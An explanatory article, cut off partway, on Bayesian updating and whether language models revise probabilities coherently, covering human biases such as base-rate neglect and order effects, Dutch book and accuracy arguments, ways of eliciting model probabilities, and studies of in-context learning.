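# Do language models update probabilities coherently as evidence arrives in sequence?

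## Bayes' rule applied step by step, and four ways to get it wrong

Bayesian updating means revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule connects the *prior*, the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, to the *posterior*, the probability they give it afterwards. Statisticians use the rule for calculation, and decision theorists and economists also use it as a standard for how anyone should adjust their beliefs.

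People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely a diagnosis or a bankruptcy is, and ask again when a test result or a news story arrives. Each answer can look reasonable by itself even when the answers are inconsistent with each other. For example, the model may end at a different probability because two stories came in the opposite order, or because one story came twice. *Coherent updating* means that every new probability follows by Bayes' rule from the earlier ones and the evidence. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone who starts with an absurd prior can update coherently and stay wrong for a long time. Someone who updates badly can also reach the right answer by luck.

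Psychologists have looked for incoherent updating in people since the 1960s, and the vocabulary for the errors of models comes largely from their work.

### Three analysts and a factory

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a certain factory will close within a year. One in five comparable factories does, so the prior is 20%. Three analysts with the same track record investigate separately. Each predicts closure for 60% of the factories that later close and 20% of those that stay open. A prediction of closure is therefore three times as likely if the factory will close as if it will stay open. This factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*, the only information from the evidence that Bayes' rule uses.

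The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The first analyst predicts closure, and the odds go from 0.25 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Counting factories gives the same answer. Out of 100 factories, 20 will close, and the analyst flags 12 of them; 80 will stay open, and the analyst flags 16 of those. Of the 28 flagged factories, 12 close, which is 43%.

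A second analyst also predicts closure, which triples the odds to 2.25 and raises the probability to 69%. The third predicts that the factory will stay open. Analysts like these make that prediction for 40% of the factories that close and 80% of those that stay open, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. The odds halve to 1.125 and the probability falls to 53%.

The final probability is the same whatever order the predictions arrive in, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. If the dissenting analyst comes first, the forecaster's probability goes to 11%, then 27%, then 53%; if the dissenter comes in the middle, it goes to 43%, then 27%, then 53%. This property is called *order invariance*, and it holds only when the order itself carries no information. Multiplying also requires the analysts to be independent, meaning that, given what actually happens to the factory, one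 analyst's prediction has no bearing on another's.

Researchers often work with *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. In natural logarithms the forecaster starts at −1.39, adds 1.10 for each prediction of closure, subtracts 0.69 for the dissent and finishes at 0.12, which is 53% once more. On this scale a given piece of evidence always moves the forecaster the same distance. In percentage points it does not: one prediction of closure is worth 23 points to someone at 20% and about 2 points to someone at 97%. A small change in a percentage is therefore no sign of stubbornness by itself. (For a coherent forecaster the possible next probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about, also average out to the current one, which is the *martingale property*.)

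### The wrong weight on the prior, or on the evidence

Suppose the forecaster hears the first analyst but forgets how few factories close, and so starts from even odds. The update then gives odds of 1 × 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75% instead of the correct 43%. This mistake is called *base-rate neglect*. It means giving the prior too little weight relative to new evidence, and here the forecaster gives it none.

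The best-known demonstration that people largely neglect prior probabilities is by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they argued that this happens because people predict whatever outcome looks most representative of the evidence. In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. If a description is three times as typical of engineers as of lawyers, the probability that the person is an engineer should be 88% in the first group and 56% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman calculated in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of 5.44 for any description, but the two groups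 gave essentially the same answers.

Another error is *conservatism*, in which someone takes the prior into account and updates in the right direction, but by less than the evidence warrants. If the forecaster gives the first analyst's report half its proper weight, the log-odds rise by 0.55 instead of 1.10. This multiplies the odds by the square root of 3 rather than 3, so the probability rises only to 30%.

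The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the name "conservatism" to the tendency to update too little. His *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) summarizes experiments that compared people's revisions with the results of Bayes' theorem. In his example, one urn of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves four red chips' worth of evidence. A single red chip would already justify 70%, so a person who gives that answer has in effect used a quarter of the evidence in the sample. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found the same tendency in three experiments, with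 a smaller shortfall where each item was weak evidence.

In 1980 the economist David Grether put both weights into one equation:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where *a* and *b* both equal 1. A value of *a* below 1 is base-rate neglect, a value of *b* below 1 is conservatism, and a value of *b* above 1 is *over-reaction*, moving further than the evidence warrants. For the factory, after the first analyst's prediction of closure, the equation gives:

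| *a* | *b* | Name | Probability of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Coherent updating | 43% |
| 0 | 1 | Complete base-rate neglect | 75% |
| 1/2 | 1 | Partial base-rate neglect | 60% |
| 1 | 1/2 | Conservatism | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | Over-reaction | 69% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Base-rate neglect with conservatism | 46% |

In the last row, a forecaster who halves both weights answers 46%, close enough to the correct 43% to look coherent. One answer to one question cannot separate the two errors. An experimenter has to vary the prior while holding the evidence fixed, as Kahneman and Tversky did, or set the prior at 50%, as Edwards did with his urns. At 50%, the log prior odds are zero, so *a* drops out of the equation and any remaining error comes from *b*. Because a person can underweight both evidence and base rates, the research that found people underweighting evidence does not contradict the research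 that found them underweighting base rates.

A low *a* moves a forecast toward 50% even when the evidence is worthless. Suppose a fourth analyst predicts closure just as often for factories that stay open as for those that close. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a forecaster at 20% should stay there. With *a* at 1/2, the forecaster moves to 33%, and a few more worthless reports would bring the forecast close to 50%.

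### Averaging where one should multiply

Order effects come from a different kind of mistake. Starting from even odds, a single prediction of closure would justify a 75% probability of closure, and a single prediction of survival would justify 33%. Suppose the forecaster instead moves halfway from the current figure to the one that the latest analyst's prediction would justify. With the dissenter last, the forecaster goes from 20% to 48%, then 61%, then 47%. With the dissenter first, the path from 20% is 27%, 51%, 63%. The same three predictions lead to different results because the last report gets half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and the earliest an eighth.

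Averaging would also keep this forecaster, who started at 20%, from ever going above 75%, no matter how many predictions of closure they heard. A forecaster already at 80% would lower their estimate after hearing another one, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 92%.

Some averages don't depend on order, though. A forecaster who kept a running mean, with equal weight on the prior and each report, would finish at 51% in all three sequences, which is close to the right answer only by accident. Passing a test of order is therefore necessary for coherence but far from sufficient.

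The standard account of order effects in people is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in full in 1992. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues summarise it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who give an estimate after every item anchor on their current position and adjust from there, and the same contrary item lowers a high position more than a low one. In a simple version, a contrary report removes a fixed share of the current probability and a supporting report closes a fixed share of the gap to 100%. If those shares are a third and 30% respectively, the factory forecaster ends at 41% when the dissenter comes last and 58% when the dissenter comes first.

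Bayes' rule also takes more points off 69% than off 20%, so doing that is not in itself an error. The simple rule goes wrong because it measures support from one end of the scale and opposition from the other, and these two operations give different results when their order is swapped. If every report points the same way, the shares multiply and the order doesn't matter. The rule therefore predicts no order effect for consistent evidence, a prediction that *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out for auditors. For mixed evidence it predicts *recency*, extra influence for whatever came last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency in experiments with mixed evidence, and more of it when the items were further apart. The effect persisted after training meant to help participants with the task.

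A recent experiment is more informative about the size of the effect. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) asked participants which of two states was true. They received four signals one at a time, each correct 60% of the time in one condition and 80% in another, and reported a probability after each. Three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied when the conflicting one arrived. Only a quarter to a third of the participants showed an order effect, so an average over all participants would have suggested a mild bias that hardly anyone had. Those who showed the effect reported final probabilities between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and often favoured the state that the evidence as a whole opposed.

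Grether's equation can also produce recency. When evidence comes in sequence, each posterior serves as the next prior, so a forecaster with *a* below 1 discounts the earliest report again at every later step. With *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 1, the three analysts bring the forecaster to 49% if the dissenter speaks last and 79% if the dissenter speaks first. Conservatism alone doesn't produce an order effect. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 1/2, the forecaster reaches the same wrong answer, 35%, in every order. An order effect in a sequence may therefore be a result of base-rate neglect. However, the equation assumes that the forecaster's current number contains everything relevant about the past. Sarnoff found that the equation fits people poorly beyond the first update, partly because they respond differently to a prior they are given than to the same figure reached through their own updating.

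### Hearing the same thing three times

*Double counting* is treating repeated or related reports as independent evidence. In our example, a colleague forwards the first analyst's prediction of closure to the forecaster, and a newsletter quotes it. If the forecaster treats the three messages as three independent reports, the odds of closure rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. The correct probability is still 43%, because once the analyst had predicted closure, the forwarded copy and the quotation would have arrived whether or not the factory was going to close.

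The forecaster can correct for this by calculating each likelihood ratio given the reports already received. An exact copy then has a ratio of 1, and a partial copy has a ratio between 1 and that of an independent report. Suppose the second analyst repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. After a first prediction of closure, the probability of a second is 80% if the factory is going to close (half of 100% plus half of 60%) and 60% if it is not (half of 100% plus half of 20%). The ratio is 4/3 instead of 3, so the probability of closure rises from 43% to 50%, rather than to the 69% it would reach if the reports were fully independent. This calculation requires some knowledge of how the analysts work, which their reports may not contain.

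Enke and Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), tested whether people correct for overlap between sources when they have all the information they need. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. In one round, described in Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. A control group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged the 12 with one of the remaining numbers: 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who noticed the overlap could undo the averaging (twice 10.5, less 12, is 9) and reach the same answer as the control group, 7.75. Taking the four reports at face value gives 9.88, because the 12 then has five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

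Enke and Zimmermann's appendix scores participants on a scale from 0 (full correction for double counting) to 1 (no correction). The median was 0.68 for participants with overlapping reports and 0.05 for those with independent ones. When the stakes were tripled, the median with overlapping reports was still 0.65. The true number in that round was 10, so the people who double counted came closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Double counting is still an error because, although the estimates are right on average, they swing too far with whatever the shared source reports.

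Double counting and over-reaction can produce the same probability. A forecaster who reaches 87% may have counted one report three times, or may have counted it once but given it three times its proper weight (*b* = 3 in Grether's equation). Telling the two apart requires an experiment that repeats the evidence.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

There are several ways to get a probability from a language model, and they do not always give the same number. Getting a number also does not settle whether the model believes anything. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of flattery in language models, uses "belief" to mean the probability it elicits, without assuming that the model has a corresponding inner state. Tests of updating do not need that assumption either, because if the probabilities elicited before and after the evidence are incoherent, anyone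 relying on them has a problem.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a percentage. Atwell and colleagues tried three versions: asking once with the randomness in the model's output turned off, asking several times with it on, and asking how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has models write out a probability for every candidate hypothesis at once, in a game of Twenty Questions and in an artificial world of proteins. A model may also answer in words such as "unlikely", which someone must then convert to a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models assign the same phrase a higher number when they otherwise rate the statement as true, so the prior affects the measurement.

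Models' stated percentages tend to cluster at the ends of the scale, and how much they do so depends on the wording of the request. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on everyday inferences, asking for the prior and the posterior in separate calls. The configurations included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B, the last with its *reasoning mode* off, so it answered without first writing out intermediate steps. When the request was for five candidate values with weights instead of a single figure, the share of answers at the extremes fell in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. Extreme answers are a problem for Bayes' rule because a stated 100% means infinite odds, which no finite evidence can lower. A researcher working in log-odds must replace 100% with something smaller. Since 99.99% is 9.2 on the log-odds scale and 99% is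 4.6, the same answer can count as twice as much certainty depending on the replacement.

Another method is to read a probability from the model's computation instead of asking the model to state one. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". This works well for one-word answers, but the probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer wording scores lower for reasons unrelated to its truth. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists this drawback. Most providers also release probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that spreading probability over 300 airports this way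 would take 300 to 900 runs of the model.

Counting a model's repeated choices is no substitute for asking it for a distribution. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model without a reasoning mode, picked a destination 300 times and named only two. When asked once for a distribution, it spread its probability over 35 destinations.

Another method is to let the model answer freely and extract its judgment in a separate step. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a now historical benchmark of 20 models, let each model reason in prose and then used a second prompt to extract the option it had chosen. A second language model can also read the prose and score it as a probability, but its interpretation then affects the measurement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used a statistical model instead.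 Nine language models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and the researchers used the statistical model to infer the single hidden number that best explained all the answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the model's other responses over 90% as well as the full set of answers did, but for weak models it did much worse.

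That result is the best reason to take stated probabilities seriously, at least from strong models. Yamin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask whether a nearly rational decision-maker could hold the stated probabilities and still act as the model does. If so, an observer who knows the stated probability should not be able to predict the outcome any better by also seeing the model's choice. If the choice does improve the prediction, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

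All of these methods are harder to apply when the model reasons before answering, because the probability it gives depends on the reasoning text. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and drew several probabilities from each reasoning text. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the reasoning texts. A prior from one call and a posterior from another can therefore differ because of the reasoning text alone, so a careful experiment has to average over repeated runs or measure that noise.

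Researchers have not settled which readout is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), some studies find that stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely, while others favour token probabilities, and the result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers are identical. The choice of readout also affects conclusions about updating. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, on 30 graduate-level science questions. The median update coefficient was about 1.06 from stated probabilities and 0.80 from token probabilities. If this coefficient is interpreted like *b* in Grether's equation, the model over-reacts slightly when judged by its stated probabilities but is conservative when judged by its token probabilities.

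## Theory: what coherence over time requires and whether training should produce it

Departures from Bayes' rule count as errors only if there is a good reason to follow the rule. Philosophers have defended it by arguing that a forecaster who breaks it would accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and would also give up accuracy.

### Losing money for certain

David Lewis devised the betting argument, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. The argument relies on a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

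Suppose a forecaster gives some piece of evidence E a 50% chance of turning up, and puts hypothesis H at 80% if it does. Even so, the forecaster plans to announce only 60% for H after seeing E. Assume too that the forecaster will buy or sell any bet at the price their current probabilities make fair. At 60%, for example, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true is worth 60 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the recipe for exploiting this. Before anyone knows whether E is true, a bookmaker sells the forecaster three tickets:

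| Ticket | Fair price | Return if E is false | Return if E is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if H and E are both true | $0.40 | $0 | $0.60 (the bookmaker buys it back) |
| $0.80 if E is false | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0 |
| $0.20 if E is true | $0.10 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The forecaster pays 90 cents and gets 80 back whether or not E is true. The first two tickets amount to a bet on H for 80 cents, with a refund if E is false. If E is true, the forecaster sells that bet for 60 cents and loses 20. The third ticket is a side bet that spreads the loss over both cases, so the forecaster is certain to lose 10 cents. If the forecaster had planned to announce more than 80%, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of every bet.

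The bookmaker has to know about the 60% in advance, so, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out, no such strategy works against someone who has no fixed plan and happens to arrive at 60%. The argument therefore applies to a policy of departing from Bayes' rule, not to every departure. This limitation matters less for a language model than for a person, because anyone with access to the model can give it the evidence beforehand and see what probability it reports.

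A forecaster can also refuse to bet. Many philosophers therefore treat the loss as a sign of inconsistency between the forecaster's plan and present probabilities, which imply different prices for the same bet.

### Losing accuracy

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for coherent updating that relies on accuracy instead of bets. They evaluated a plan for updating by how accurate the forecaster now expects it to be. One measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. Suppose the forecaster thinks H is 80% likely if E turns up. Announcing 60% after seeing E then has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, while announcing 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. No other number has an expected score as low as 80% does, so a forecaster who plans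 to announce 60% has chosen a plan that they themselves expect to be less accurate.

Both arguments assume that the forecaster starts with a full list of hypotheses and a correct idea of what evidence might arrive, so neither helps when a new hypothesis appears. A forecaster who never considered that the owner might turn the factory into a warehouse has no earlier conditional probability to stick to.

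A forecaster can also err by modelling the evidence wrongly. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, notes that the betting theorems assume that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, and that without this assumption some people who break Bayes' rule escape the sure loss. The assumption can easily fail. In the factory example, suppose a colleague looks through all three analysts' predictions and passes on one prediction of closure if there is any. A forecaster who hears "the first analyst predicts closure" could have heard the same about the second, and both could be true. At least one of the three predicts closure for 94% of the factories that close and 49% of those that stay open, so the message has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 rather than 3. The correct posterior is 32%, but a forecaster who applies Bayes' rule to the analyst's prediction and ignores how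 it was selected gets 43%.

Sometimes the order of the evidence is informative. An analyst who reports second may have read the first analyst's report, and a newspaper editor puts the biggest story first. In such cases, a forecaster who reaches the same probability regardless of the order is making a mistake.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to move in a particular direction. The proof takes one line:

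P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

The left side is the weighted average of the possible posteriors and the right side is the prior, so the martingale property follows. In the factory example, the first analyst has a 28% chance of predicting closure, which would raise the forecaster's probability to 43%, and a 72% chance of predicting the opposite, which would lower it to 11%. The weighted average is 12% plus 8%, or 20%, which equals the forecaster's starting probability. The same step applies after each new report, so the property holds over any number of reports.

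The forecaster in the betting example violates it. If they would put H at 20% when E is false, their prior for H is 50%, but the two probabilities they plan to announce, 60% and 20%, average 40%. This ten-point gap corresponds to the ten cents the bookmaker gains.

As a test of coherence, the property catches some errors much better than others. A forecaster who neglects base rates completely goes to 75% or 33% after the first analyst's report, which averages 45%, an enormous drift from 20%. One who gives the evidence half its proper weight goes to 30% or 15%, which averages 19%, so conservatism is almost invisible here. A forecaster who never updates at all passes perfectly. (The Martingale Score, a measure for forecasts of real events, checks whether the current probability predicts the direction of the next revision.)

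A predictable revision isn't always irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Talbott's example of a woman who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti about one day in ten, she will put the probability that she had it that night at 10%. She can foresee this drop, but it gives her no reason to be less confident today. A chatbot that loses the start of a long conversation is in much the same position, so a fair test has to keep all the evidence in the model's context.

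### From next-token training to coherence

The accuracy argument also gives a reason to expect coherent updating from language models, because their basic training punishes inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the correct conditional probability of an event is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1−*q*)² + (1−*p*)*q*² = *p*(1−*p*) + (*q*−*p*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. *Log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, works the same way. Reporting *q* adds an expected penalty of

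*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1−*p*) log((1−*p*)/(1−*q*))

This is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are equal. Saying 60% when the correct probability is 80% gives a divergence of 0.13 bits. Under either score, a forecaster who minimises expected loss at every step reports the conditional probability each time. As shown above, the expected value of the next conditional probability equals the current one, so the forecaster satisfies the martingale property without aiming to.

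Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and they score it by log loss. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give each token its conditional probability given the text so far. Even an imperfect model has one kind of coherence, because it computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, and so in principle defines a single distribution over whole texts. If it writes many continuations of a sentence, its probability for a particular word at a particular later position will average out to the probability it gave at the start.

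That guarantee covers the probabilities of words, but people want the probabilities of events. Writers mention plane crashes far more often than safe landings, so a model that predicted text perfectly would not perfectly predict how flights end. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether answers to separately worded prompts are consistent with each other.

Real models also differ from perfectly trained ones in other ways. A finite network only approximates the conditional probabilities, and training does little to make it accurate on prompts unlike anything in its data. Most developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions or complete tasks, usually with rewards that don't score probabilities.

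Position encoding is another obstacle. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that need an extra signal marking each token's position, and this signal lets the order of the evidence affect the answer. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips, with four common encodings and with none. Without an encoding, order made no difference, as the networks' design guaranteed. With any of the four, order affected the prediction only slightly, with a variance across orderings of at most about one in a million. Predictions from pretrained models varied far more when the same group permuted their examples. So the encoding makes order effects possible, but their size must depend largely on what the model has learned. Much of that learning is useful, since the order of sentences in ordinary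 text carries information.

### Do examples in a prompt work like evidence?

Researchers have fought most of this out over *in-context learning*, a model's adjustment to material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the adjustment is Bayesian updating about what kind of document the model is reading. In their example, a prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". Each kind of document, or "concept", predicts these examples more or less well. The model's prediction is an average over concepts:

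P(output given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt)

As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability shifts to the concept of a short biography, in which nationality follows name, and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word.

Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable text under any concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the method still works if the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, the right concept is among those it trained on, and each example carries more information about the concept, measured by KL divergence, than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. Then, as the number of examples grows, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. The theorem covers only the top answer, so a model could satisfy it and still assign badly wrong probabilities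 to its answers.

To test the idea, the group generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small networks on them from scratch. The networks answered without a reasoning step. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. It did not improve when all the training documents came from one concept, and the networks failed on concepts missing from the training data. Rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy of a four-layer transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theory allows some dependence on order, because neighbouring examples are not independent under the training distribution, but it does not explain a change that large.

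Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the hypothesis on commercial and open models that are now outdated and had no reasoning mode: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their motivating example is a clinical trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A company has a model invent the other 50 and then decides whether to stop the trial. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the model's prediction for patient 51 should match its prediction for patient 100. Inventing the patients in between adds no information, so on average it should not change the prediction.

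This martingale property is stricter than the one a model satisfies automatically. It compares predictions for different positions in the sequence, and those predictions match only if the model treats the positions alike.

In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 coin flips, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and had them continue the sequence. They then compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. Over 25 further flips, most models' continuations differed from the reference model's by no more than chance would explain, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When the continuations ran to 100 flips, more models drifted. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

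One explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. Another explanation is fine-tuning. On the coin flips, the large GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. This is consistent with later training damaging what next-token training produced, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish it.

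These results refute the claim that the tested models were exactly Bayesian. A statistical test can reject a hypothesis because of a tiny deviation, though, so they leave open how much the deviations cost. Chlon and colleagues take up that question. Their starting point is that a model's expected log loss, beyond that of a Bayesian predictor whose assumptions are true, equals the sum of the KL divergences between the two predictions at each step. They then split the average loss over orderings into two parts:

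average loss of a single ordering = loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using only one ordering

Suppose the correct probability is 80%, and the model says 70% when the evidence comes in one order and 90% when it comes in the other. The average of the two answers is correct, so its excess loss is zero. The separate answers have excess losses of 0.04 and 0.06 bits, about 0.05 on average, all of which comes from the model's dependence on order. In this sense, a model can be Bayesian "in expectation" without being Bayesian in any particular run.

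Whether the averaged prediction is close to Bayesian is an empirical question. Chlon and colleagues read next-token probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, both 2024 models that answered without reasoning. After 256 coin flips, using a single ordering added 0.020 bits of loss per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. These figures show that the models were accurate, but they barely distinguish Bayesian prediction from simple counting, because the two give almost the same answer after 256 flips. Short sequences separate the two better. After four symbols from a four-symbol alphabet, the order-averaged prediction of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian answer and 0.88 bits from the raw frequencies, which give almost no probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

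Order effects can matter even when they add little to log loss. In the 70% and 90% example, the loss is only 0.05 bits, but anyone who acts at a threshold of 80% would do opposite things depending on which report came first. The group's theorem only loosely limits how far apart two orderings can typically be for a given loss, so an excess of 0.020 bits is compatible with a typical gap of up to 17 percentage points. Log loss is therefore a poor measure for someone who needs a single answer, though it is reasonable for someone who scores thousands of predictions.

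Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the dispute from coin flips to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and OLMo-3-7B (2025) answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line and without reasoning, with all earlier answers in view. At each step they recorded the exact probability the model gave every option. A model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. In their illustration with Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized.

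Kim and colleagues interpret the settled distribution as the model's true belief, which the model fails to reach at once. Their accuracy figures make that hard to accept. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B got 78% right when asked once and 50% when they took the model's answer from the repeated sequence. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first put five "seed" answers, sampled independently from the model, into the prompt. Seeding also reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

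Less drift did not reliably come with better calibrated probabilities. After fine-tuning, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 7 percentage points across five seeds, compared with 11 for a single direct answer. On a set of school science questions, tested with one seed, the gap grew from 13 points to 19.

Stability is also a weak standard in this set-up. A model that starts at 60% for option A and then repeats its first answer forever satisfies the martingale property, because its probability for A goes to 100% if that answer is A and to 0% if it isn't, which averages 60%. But the model's own random pick is no evidence about which option is correct, so a coherent forecaster of the correct answer would stay at 60%.

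### Goldstein's argument that coherence is impossible

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence has a more basic cause than imperfect training. When someone asks a model for a probability, it selects a likely continuation of the text, and the most likely answers to two such questions need not be coherent with each other.

His example uses two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is unsure which of three views about their chances is right:

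| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always outputs its most probable answer, it gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because the second and third views agree on the last question and together outweigh the first. A bookmaker who sells the model $100 bets on A and on B at those prices, and buys a $100 bet on "A or B" from it, makes $40 whatever happens. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is no better, because the model's answers then conflict from one call to the next.

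The example concerns probabilities at one time, but it also applies to updating. If a model gives 30% for A and 30% for "A or B", someone using those figures should conclude that A is certain once they learn that one of the two has happened. The same model would give 43% if asked directly for the probability of A given that news, which follows from the first view. The weighted averages give 46%.

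Goldstein ran no experiment, and the example's token probabilities are invented, so the argument depends on whether a model must work this way. The weighted averages in the table suggest that it doesn't have to. They are coherent, and anyone can recover them from the same token probabilities by averaging many sampled answers or by reading off the probability of each percentage. The incoherence comes from treating a single answer as the model's probability.

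The architecture also allows a network to work out the average internally and put nearly all its token probability on "21%". Goldstein considers this reply and answers that training discourages such certainty, because the training texts contain many different claims about likelihood. That may be true of next-token training, but it isn't true of fine-tuning that scores the stated number against what happens. Under the Brier score, the best single answer for A is 21%, so this kind of training rewards the concentration he thinks unlikely, which makes "never" too strong.

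The risk in this argument is real for people who collect each probability in a fresh call, as many forecasting systems do. Goldstein grants that a capable model could stay coherent within one conversation, where its earlier answers of 30% and 40% are in the context and it can add them to get 70%. Reasoning before the answer lets a model do similar arithmetic, but only on the estimates it produces in that call. Separate calls can still give inconsistent probabilities because, as Smolin and Wilder found, the answer depends heavily on which reasoning text the model happens to write.

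## Experiments in which the correct posterior is known

The most direct test of updating uses problems in which the experimenter chooses the prior and the process that generates the evidence, and so can calculate the one correct posterior. Edwards did this with poker chips, and many experiments on language models resemble his.

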